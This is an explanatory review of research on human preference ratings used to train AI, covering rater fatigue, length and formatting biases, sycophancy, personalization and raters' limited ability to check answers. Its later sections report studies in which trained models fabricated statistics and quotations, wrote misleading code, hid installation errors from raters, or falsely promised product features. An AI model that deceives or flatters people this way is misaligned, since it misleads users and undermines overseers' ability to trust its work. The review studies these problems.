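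Labelers who answer "don't know" are admitting ignorance, not reporting that two things are equal, as they would with a tie. Survey researchers have argued for years about whether to offer this option, since it lets lazy respondents avoid the question. In labeling, that fear looks exaggerated so far. Eckman and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Beck and colleagues offered the option to half of their labelers. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. In another study that Eckman and colleagues cite, labelers could flag their answers as uncertain. They did so more often for some kinds of text, and a model trained on the data also did poorly on those kinds.

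So few people chose "don't know" that the option can't have removed many non-attitudes. People who were unsure may have preferred to guess, or the tweets may have seemed easy to judge. Raters might choose "don't know" more often on a question that requires expertise, such as whether a reply about blood clots is accurate, and that would give the developer a reason to find a better qualified rater.

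### What changes over a long session

Raters answer the same question over and over, so practice, boredom and the items they have already seen can change their answers. An ordinary insult may look mild after a very hateful post, which psychologists call a contrast effect. The opposite is an assimilation effect, where one item makes the next seem more like it, as when one corrupt politician makes the others look corrupt.

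In some labeling studies, answers do drift. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people became less likely to flag tweets as the task went on, though the experiment wasn't designed in a way that could show why. In Kern's experiment, raters who judged offensive language first flagged 59.0% of tweets, while those who had already judged all their tweets for hate speech flagged 54.4%. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have affected the second batch. Contrast could also explain the gap, because an insult may seem less offensive to someone who has just spent 50 screens looking for hate speech.

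The order of the two questions about a single tweet has a less certain effect. Kern and colleagues report that in Beck's 2022 experiment, people labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In their own larger experiment, the figures were 29.6% and 28.2%, a difference in the same direction but about a fifth of the size.

In the best measurement of drift in ratings of AI replies, Broukhim and colleagues had people judge 20 pairs each. The average score stayed the same from beginning to end, although people got faster. The researchers took this to mean that people became more efficient, not that they put in less effort, which seems reasonable for a session of about half an hour. The result is weak evidence about someone who rates replies all day, and a steady average doesn't rule out growing random error.

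Speed is a poor sign of fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studies tweets that three people labeled for positive or negative feeling. The three people worked faster and agreed less often in later batches. But the time between labels was nearly identical for the tweets they agreed on and those they didn't, so working quickly on a particular tweet didn't make disagreement more likely. The paper attributes both trends to declining engagement, which is plausible, but the researchers inferred engagement from the labels and their timing. The three people agreed most when they labeled a tweet within minutes of each other, perhaps because they shared an understanding of borderline cases or because those tweets came from early batches.

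Drift of this kind also distorts comparisons less than scores. A rater who becomes harsher through the day will score the last replies lower than equally good earlier ones, but will still judge two replies by the same standard if they appear together. Developers who collect scores or safety labels can randomize the order of items for each rater, as Eckman and colleagues recommend, so that no reply always comes last.

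### Could strain change what raters prefer?

Randomizing the order doesn't help if working conditions change what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or distressing material could have this effect. They worry that because raters at the same firm often share a workload, a manager and a stream of content, their preferences could shift together, and checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the shift.

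If the probability of preferring one reply depends on the rater's state, the reward model learns the average over all states in the data. Suppose raters choose reply A 55% of the time when rested and 40% of the time when strained. If strained raters make 40% of the judgments, A wins only 49% of the time overall (0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 40). Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't correct this, because the error is systematic.

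Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and report no experiment in which strain changed a comparison of AI replies. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological harm comes from people who moderate content or label dangerous material, and that there is much less about people who rank replies. If workers move between the two kinds of task, strain could carry over from one to the other, but nobody has shown that it does. They propose five testable predictions and an audit of publicly available models, which would partly look for a style that validates the user's feelings early and intensely.

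Auditing finished models is a weak test of whether distress or fatigue changes raters' choices, because a model could also pick up an emotional style from its other training data, its instructions or the tastes of rested raters. A more informative test would randomly assign raters to an hour of distressing or neutral labeling, then have them all compare the same pairs of replies. Developers could also check their own records for raters whose choices change after a difficult shift. Public datasets seldom allow this check because they rarely record what a rater saw earlier or how long they had been working.

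## Which features of an AI answer sway raters who were asked about something else?

Raters infer whether a reply is accurate or helpful from its length, layout and tone, because they can't observe its quality directly. These cues can mislead them, but they can also be things raters want. A rater might choose a long reply because they mistake length for accuracy or because they want the extra detail, and the recorded rating is the same in both cases.

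### Length

Raters usually vote for the longer answer. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a public vote on ten chatbots that AI agents had trained. Visitors asked a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and voted for the better one. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share rose with the gap in length, from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a similar pattern in speech, with a 12.9% bias toward longer replies among people and a 17.3% bias among AI judges.

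Comparing the information in two answers takes effort, but raters can see at a glance which is longer, so they may be tempted to judge by length. Longer answers often do contain more information, though. In the first round, 21% of the lowest-rated chatbot's answers were under 150 characters, which is too short for many questions.

Some raters also ask for longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed the PRISM dataset, whose participants could comment on their conversations. Automatic text rules detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. The typical PRISM reply was only 57 words long, so people may have found the replies too brief.

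PRISM participants rewarded length too. Among replies to the same prompt, a reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale, after allowing for the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. Length had a stronger link to the scores than any of the 11 other text features in the analysis. The reward for length was larger when the user's prompt was long or the conversation was about a controversial topic. This is easier to explain if people want more detail on complicated questions than if they reward length automatically.

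### Why votes can't isolate one feature

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of replies about a swollen calf and care only whether a reply tells the user to see a doctor. In 50 pairs only the longer reply gives this advice, in 10 only the shorter one does, and in the other 40 either both do or neither does. If raters choose at random in those 40, the longer reply wins about 70 times (50 + 20), even though no rater cares about length.

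A statistician could find this by looking only at the 40 pairs that don't differ on the advice, where length makes no difference. But that works only if someone has recorded which replies gave the advice, and real replies differ in many ways that nobody records.

A controlled rewrite isolates the effect of one feature by changing it and leaving the rest of the reply alone. Half the raters compare the original with a competing reply, and the other half compare the rewrite with the same competitor. If raters are assigned at random, a difference in votes too large to be luck must come from the rewrite. *DynaCF* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models. It keeps the prompt and the losing reply fixed, rewrites the winning reply in a plainer format or tone, and checks whether the rewrite still wins.

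*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. Judges who like length for its own sake and judges who care about quality will both prefer a complete answer to a cut one, but only those who like length will prefer a padded answer to the original. Of the AI judges tested, Claude came closest to judging by quality. It chose the complete answer 96% of the time and leaned slightly against padding. The study didn't test human raters, but developers could give them the same test.

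Rewrites can't isolate every feature. Adding 200 words to a reply means adding either information or padding, a problem that also affected the legal answers that Yang and colleagues lengthened. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that perfect rewrites aren't achievable and uses a language model to approximate them. To check such approximations, *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two AI models score each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changed the intended feature and preserved everything else.

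### Lists, headings and bold text

Lists and headings make a reply easier to skim, and they can also make it look better organized than it is. Arena rankings estimate how much voters reward such features by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + g × z)))

Here z is how far answer A exceeds answer B on a feature, and g is how strongly voters reward that feature. To calculate z for length, for example, the ranking first divides the difference between the two lengths by their total, so 300 words against 100 gives 200 / 400 = 0.5. It then converts this to standard deviations, so a z of 1 is a typical gap.

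The table shows Huang and colleagues' estimates converted to vote shares. Each percentage is the share of votes an answer would get against an equally good one if it scored one standard deviation higher on that feature alone. A feature with no effect would give 50%.

| Feature | First round | Second round | Arena.ai, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 54% (49–59) | 60% (56–64) | 56% |
| List items | 57% (53–62) | 56% (52–59) | 51% |
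| Headings | 50% (45–54) | 53% (50–56) | 51% |
| Bold text | 56% (51–61) | 50% (46–54) | 50% |

*The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.*

The two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, so the estimates are rough. Voters rewarded lists in both rounds, but bold text clearly helped only in the first round and length only in the second. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so these effects are hard to separate in a small sample. Arena.ai, a large public leaderboard, found almost no effect of lists or bold text in 2024.

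A leaderboard can use these estimates to rank chatbots by r alone, as if all their answers had the same style. Arena.ai has done so by default since May 2025. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' vote, NVIDIA's own chatbot beat the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161 before this adjustment, but afterward the two were nearly level, at 1,094 and 1,095. But the estimate for length also includes the value of any extra information in longer answers, so ranking by r alone may penalize a chatbot for being thorough.

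When raters are asked which reply they prefer, the effect of formatting looks more like taste than error. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, studied Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments from people in five countries. At equal length, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a reply's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, equivalent to a drop from 74% to 26%. Raters disagreed about this more than about any other feature, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. But when raters are asked which reply is more accurate, bullet points shouldn't affect their answer.

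### Confident tone

People who know a subject well often talk about it confidently, but a language model can produce any tone on request, so a confident tone is a worse clue to accuracy in a chatbot's reply than in a person's. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested raters by giving models hidden instructions to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and crowdworkers marked the errors in them. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

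The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in every kind of answer, but they missed more in the assertive ones. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, probably because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Since the task asked about facts, the crowdworkers were making mistakes, not expressing a preference for confidence. Complicated language did not have the same effect.

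The hidden instructions changed more than the tone of the answers. Models told to sound unsure refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%. The researchers left refusals out of the main analysis, but the remaining answers still differed in length and content. The researchers also knew what they expected to find when they checked the facts, and the models date from 2023. Rewriting answers to change only the tone of each claim would be a cleaner test, but even that is difficult because "this may be a clot" is a weaker claim than "this is a clot".

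Raters may also form one overall impression and apply it to every question. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different request, the raters correctly called it irrelevant. They also marked more factual errors in it, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

Later work on preferences suggests that raters punish evasion more than caution. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 points. That feature combines hedging with dodging the question, but Chen and colleagues measured the two separately in PRISM. Refusals and AI disclaimers lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 2 points per standard deviation, while cautious phrases barely lowered it. PRISM's participants, who often discussed contentious topics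 like abortion, were also less likely to choose replies that asserted definite opinions. These findings are about which replies people like, so they don't contradict the evidence that raters overlook errors in assertive replies.

### Agreement with the user

A woman with a swollen calf asked whether she had pulled a muscle, and she chose the reply that agreed she had. Raters may prefer a reply that agrees with them because it is pleasant, or because they already believe the claim and so think the reply is correct. AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy.

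Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters prefer replies that match the user's views, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 label each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or empathetic, then estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest, and truthfulness also helped.

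For "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models", researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote persuasive replies that agreed with them. Crowdworkers without internet access compared these with replies that explained the mistake. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment tested whether they could resist a convincing falsehood, not whether they liked hearing their own beliefs repeated.

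A Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), has since separated justified agreement from flattery. It used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. On a sample of 299 replies, the model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of most human checkers 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Chosen reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen reply agreed less |
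|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, partly because ties were so common. Without ties, the reply that agreed more won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. That is roughly the size of the effect Sharma and colleagues found. But the new figures don't control for other features, so the replies that agreed more may also have been better in other ways.

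Bhattacharjee and colleagues also conclude that the preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This holds in HH-RLHF, where the gap between the first and last columns was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger for those invalid claims (23.4 points) than for valid factual ones (14.2). Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against agreeing with the invalid claims. Calling agreement an error therefore requires checking the claim, and most preference datasets include no such check.

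### Familiar phrasing

Familiar text is easy to read, and research suggests that people think more highly of easy-to-read messages, whatever their content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the resulting preference typicality bias and states that raters systematically prefer familiar text to novel alternatives. It doesn't report its own measurement, and there is less evidence about people for this feature than for the others.

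*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) measures familiarity by how easily a language model can predict the text, and points out a problem with this explanation, which is that unpredictable text is often defective. When developers make a model choose less likely words, its writing becomes a little more novel but also more incoherent. Raters who avoid unusual text may therefore be avoiding its incoherence rather than its unfamiliarity.

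In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that recommending off-the-beaten-path options lowered a reply's chance of winning by 7 points. That preference may well be reasonable, since someone visiting Rome for the first time may want to see the Colosseum. The finding also concerns unfamiliar ideas rather than unfamiliar wording. To test wording, researchers would restate the same facts in fresher language and confirm that the new version is just as clear before asking raters to compare the two. Even then, whether a preference for familiar wording is an error would depend on the task, because standard terms help readers follow a medical explanation, while familiarity makes a joke less funny.

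### Finding what a dataset rewards

Testing for specific features, such as length or flattery, can't reveal ones that researchers didn't think to look for. Movva and colleagues instead developed a way to extract features from a dataset automatically.

The researchers turn each reply into a list of numbers, as Ghafouri and colleagues did with prompts, and subtract one reply's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs these differences from a limited set of features. It can use only 32 features for the whole dataset and about four for a typical pair, so it tends to pick out recurring contrasts, such as one reply using emojis when the other doesn't. Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the replies differ. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature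 if the description doesn't fit. Finally, they estimate how each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant.

The features recovered about 67% of the predictive power of a full reward model, measured as improvement over guessing. In 60% of the cases where raters explained a choice, the explanation fit one of the features active in that pair of answers, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

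The method showed that preferences conflict across datasets. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered that chance by 14 points. Reddit users preferred slang and jokes, whereas PRISM's participants preferred a neutral, formal tone. Reddit users also liked replies that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment's raters disliked them. Developers often mix such datasets for training, so these preferences may cancel out or combine unpredictably.

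Some of the conflict comes from differences in the replies that raters chose between. PRISM's models differed in style and in willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four replies that reflected different values, so its replies differed more in content. A dataset can't show how raters feel about refusals if none of its replies refuse.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether any of these features caused the choices. In Community Alignment, for example, replies that mentioned environmental sustainability had a 34-point lower chance of winning. Raters probably disliked these mentions because the prompts had little to do with sustainability. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalize any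 mention of sustainability, including in replies to people who ask about it.

### What people say they value

PRISM's participants rated the importance of several qualities before they saw any replies. On average, they rated helpfulness and factuality about 90 out of 100, and reflecting their own values 54. Chen and colleagues asked whether these stated priorities matched what the same people later rated highly. They analyzed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 replies, comparing each reply only with others to the same prompt.

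The analysis used 12 features calculated from the text of each reply. Seven stood in for qualities the survey had asked about, such as a count of numbers and capitalized words for "factual and informative". The other five, including length, lists and refusals, measured things the survey hadn't asked about. These five explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven that stood in for people's stated priorities.

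People who know what they want should reward a quality more if they consider it more important. By the text measures, when a quality was one standard deviation more important to someone, the reward for it rose by only 0.08 rating points on average, which could easily be chance.

The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured the qualities by other people's perceptions. Participants had rated how factual, creative or safe their chosen replies were. The researchers used half of the participants to calculate each of the 21 models' average rating for each quality, then tested the other half. The reward rose by 0.93 points. People who cared more about factuality gave higher scores to replies from models that the first half had found factual. A blend of all 12 text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's perceptions, gave an intermediate result of 0.42.

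The text measures probably failed because they didn't capture well what they were meant to measure. The count of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to whether participants found a reply factual and informative, while length was modestly related. Someone could consistently reward factual replies without this appearing in the count. Reputations also average many people's views, so they are less noisy than a measurement of one reply.

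Models with a good reputation for one quality usually had a good reputation for the others, so the result could reflect overall quality. To check, the researchers paired each priority with reputation for a different quality, such as the importance people gave to safety with a model's reputation for creativity. The effect disappeared, so people were rewarding the particular qualities they had named.

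These findings suggest that people know which qualities they value but not which features of a text make it seem to have those qualities. The reasons raters gave for their choices fit this explanation. Raters who said they chose a reply because it was factual had usually also rated it as factual, but the reasons were only weakly related to the reply's measured features. These results don't show that people reward real accuracy, since most raters could be mistaking confidence for accuracy.

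People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones, but the relative importance people assigned to the seven qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded length. A developer who wants to know how long replies should be would do better to ask about length than about helpfulness.

### How much does it help to know the rater?

If tastes differ, information about a rater should help predict that person's choices. Chen and colleagues tested this on conversations they had held back from training. A simple model trained on everyone's ratings picked the higher-rated of two replies 65.8% of the time. Of the personal information they tried, a person's written feedback from other conversations helped most, raising accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and demographic information made the predictions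 worse. A more flexible model with no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

People differed most in how they responded to length. On the study's standardized scale, the average reward for length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these differences follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies. They are hard to identify because the typical participant had only six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated.

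Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalization in *PRISM-X* by bringing back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The versions were an ordinary Llama model, one given instructions based on the participant's profile, one trained on everybody's PRISM ratings, and one whose training also adapted to the participant's own ratings. Participants preferred both versions trained on ratings to the other two, but adapting to the individual added only a marginal gain. The trained versions were also wordier and more flattering, which may partly explain why participants preferred them.

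The two studies aren't independent, because both learned people's tastes from the same short PRISM histories. Personalization may work better when it focuses on one feature that people clearly disagree about. Movva and colleagues adjusted their predictions only for whether each rater preferred lists or paragraphs. With 16 conversations per rater, their measure of accuracy rose by up to 1.1 points, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100.

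## What do ratings measure when raters cannot check the answer?

Learning a rater's tastes doesn't help when the rater wants a correct answer but can't tell which one is correct. Such a rater chooses the answer that looks correct. If that answer is wrong, the rater still wanted a correct answer but was mistaken about which one it was, as with the woman who believed the false claim about clots.

Showing raters the facts would reveal whether they chose a reply because of a false belief or a matter of taste. Suppose two raters choose a reply that tells a lively story about a treaty but gets its date wrong. One chooses it because they enjoy the story, and the other because they think the date is right. Only the second rater will switch after seeing the correct date.

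### Answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five hired raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading it all would take roughly 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

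The researchers paid more for accurate judgments. Raters in the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students earned $9 if they were certain and right, and $1 if they were certain and wrong. The researchers had already dismissed candidates who were careless or agreed blindly with the model in a trial round.

For each task, the raters judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had written them before or after RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they simulated one by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

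| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved under any of the rewards. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it shows which version's errors were more convincing. After the model was trained on the first reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

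Raters didn't try less hard with the trained models. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for more than 70% of the raters under each reading reward and for 90% of the students, so a few gullible people don't explain the increase.

The trained reading model made up statistics and quotations that supported its answer, while those the original model made up were often irrelevant. The trained model also stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's passed 58.3%. The students easily caught the error in the original model's program but found nothing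 wrong with the trained model's.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore probably caused most of the effect.

### Would ordinary training do the same?

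The models in this study were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and the time limits were tight. The simulated reward for programs was a reasonable stand-in for human judgment, since its correlation with the students' judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student and another. Still, it is easier for a model to write programs that pass two fixed tests than programs that pass the tests ten people each make up.

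A more serious objection concerns the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. The training software cut each story off after 482 tokens. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that about 86–88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. The model therefore could seldom find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't identify it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

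They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that could take in whole stories and reason before answering, and also gave the stories to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near 50%, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the original model didn't become more accurate. The slight drop in its accuracy must also have had another cause, such as the older model.

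Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three rewards and didn't repeat the human study. The repaired model made fewer errors, but people might still find the remaining errors more convincing than before. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues didn't run a corrected version of that experiment.

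Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers say they left the information out deliberately, because real raters also judge with limited information. But a rater with three minutes and the passage has more information than a reward model without the passage, and the original paper doesn't mention the restriction. Its results are better evidence of what happens when the reward contains almost no information about accuracy than of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. When the reward model and the trained model both had the story, answering correctly became a good way to earn a high score.

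The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial products trained on feedback from users rather than hired raters.

### A hidden error and a reported one

Whether an AI can get a higher rating by misleading the rater depends on what the rater can see and what they assume about the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues developed a theory of this problem, which they call partial observability, in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their main example, an AI assistant installs software for a user, and the rater sees only a log.

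Suppose an installation fails, and the assistant can either leave the error message in the log or suppress it. A failed installation scores −5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts another r points. If r is 5, the failure scores −5 with the message left in and −10 with it suppressed, so a rater who saw everything would prefer the assistant that left it in.

With a silent log, the rater doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation, which would be worth 0. If the rater thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure, the silent log is worth −3 on average (0.3 × −10). That looks 2 points better than the reported failure, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the rater chooses it 88% of the time. If h is the rater's estimate of the chance of a hidden failure, hiding the error looks better whenever:

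h × (5 + r) < 5

When r is 5, this means any h below 50%. The rater dislikes hidden errors, but the training still rewards the assistant for hiding them. The assistant doesn't have to intend to deceive, because silent logs earn a higher reward whatever the reason for the silence.

More suspicious raters would stop this but could cause a different problem. If h is 80%, a silent log gets −8, so hiding a failure no longer benefits the assistant. But an assistant that sensibly skips a risky installation leaves the same silent log and also gets −8 instead of 0. Training could then teach it to attempt the installation just to have something to show in the log.

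Lang and colleagues call hiding errors deceptive inflation, because it makes the rater overestimate the assistant. Overjustification is their term for giving up real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if the behavior that looks best to the rater differs from the behavior that is best, training must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that raters don't know how the assistant tends to behave. A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how often the assistant hid errors would allow for this, and the problem would disappear.

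A developer who knew what raters assumed could correct for it during training. In four small simulations with artificial raters, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior, but a version that accounted for the raters' beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the comparisons didn't contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were switched off, so comparing logs can't show how much the rater would mind having them switched off. Real developers would also have to estimate h for each rater. As an alternative, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgments from raters who see everything with many cheap ones from raters who see only part.

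### Judging after the consequences

A developer can also ask for the rating later, when the rater knows how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this hindsight feedback. Its main example is a shopping chatbot that can see the features of three products, while the customer can't. If the chatbot says that two of the three televisions have 8K resolution, a customer who wants it may give a high rating and only later discover that neither does.

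Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people act on bad medical advice so they can rate it would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the consequences. To train one chatbot, they had an AI model play a customer who decided what to buy, learned whether the product met the customer's needs, and only then compared two conversations. They trained another chatbot with ordinary RLHF, in which the simulated customer gave feedback before learning the outcome.

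The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Each person shopped with one chatbot, rated it, learned whether their purchase met the requirements, and rated it again. In the table, utility is −1 for a purchase that doesn't meet the requirements, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with 1 for the lowest price.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
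| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction before the outcome was not significantly related to utility.

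The study used only ten shopping scenarios, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of advice. It also gave no further information to people who bought nothing, so hindsight could reveal a bad purchase but not that the chatbot had wrongly discouraged someone from buying a good product. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports more evidence that RLHF makes models indifferent to the truth, but its test of RLHF used models that Liang and colleagues had trained, so it isn't an independent replication.

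Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the simulation is inaccurate. The simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims to work out what happens, so falsely promising that a television has 8K resolution doesn't improve the simulated outcome or earn the chatbot a higher rating.

Showing raters a simulated outcome doesn't remove the simulator's own mistakes. Suppose the simulator works from the false premise that a blood clot always makes both legs swell. It then shows the woman with one swollen calf resting and recovering, so a rater who doubted the false advice may now approve it. The danger is greatest when the same model gives the advice and simulates the result, because the simulation will tend to repeat the advice's errors. A list of product features can settle whether a television has 8K resolution, but there is no such list for checking simulations of most medical or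 legal advice. Even an accurate simulation can lead raters to approve bad advice that happened to turn out well, unless they see the full range of likely outcomes.

### Better raters, more time and more votes

Expert raters can check claims that other people have to take on trust, but expertise is expensive. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people had to describe videos in precise technical terms, and new recruits typically took 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. This training was the project's largest single cost and the main reason it limited its first release to about 4,000 videos.

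Expert raters also need enough time to check an answer. The students in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced programmers who could run the code, but even before RLHF they misjudged 31% of the programs in the ten minutes they had. In the reading task, the official answers came from three to five people who had no time limit. Raters with three minutes disagreed with those answers about 40% of the time before RLHF. Time pressure can't explain the whole gap, because the raters also read an argument that was often for the wrong answer. Giving some raters 30 minutes and others three would isolate the effect of time.

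Adding more raters helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. If five such raters made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that part of the error was systematic, with some sentences misleading many raters at once.

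Paying raters for accuracy doesn't give them knowledge they lack. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-suggested labels for tables of emissions data, and offering bonuses to the best performers didn't improve accuracy. People with less favorable attitudes to AI did better, mainly because they corrected more of its mistakes.

### Critiques and debates written by AI

An AI model can read a long passage or search the web much faster than a rater can, so developers have tried using one model to help people judge another. A single AI adviser may not help, because the rater cannot easily tell whether it is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers then had one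 AI model argue for a statement they had assigned to it, whether right or wrong. People's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Other participants read a debate in which two copies of the same model argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The improvement was significant, but the group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. With weighted voting among several judges, accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from significant. The 507 participants were divided among five experiments, so each result depends on roughly a hundred people.

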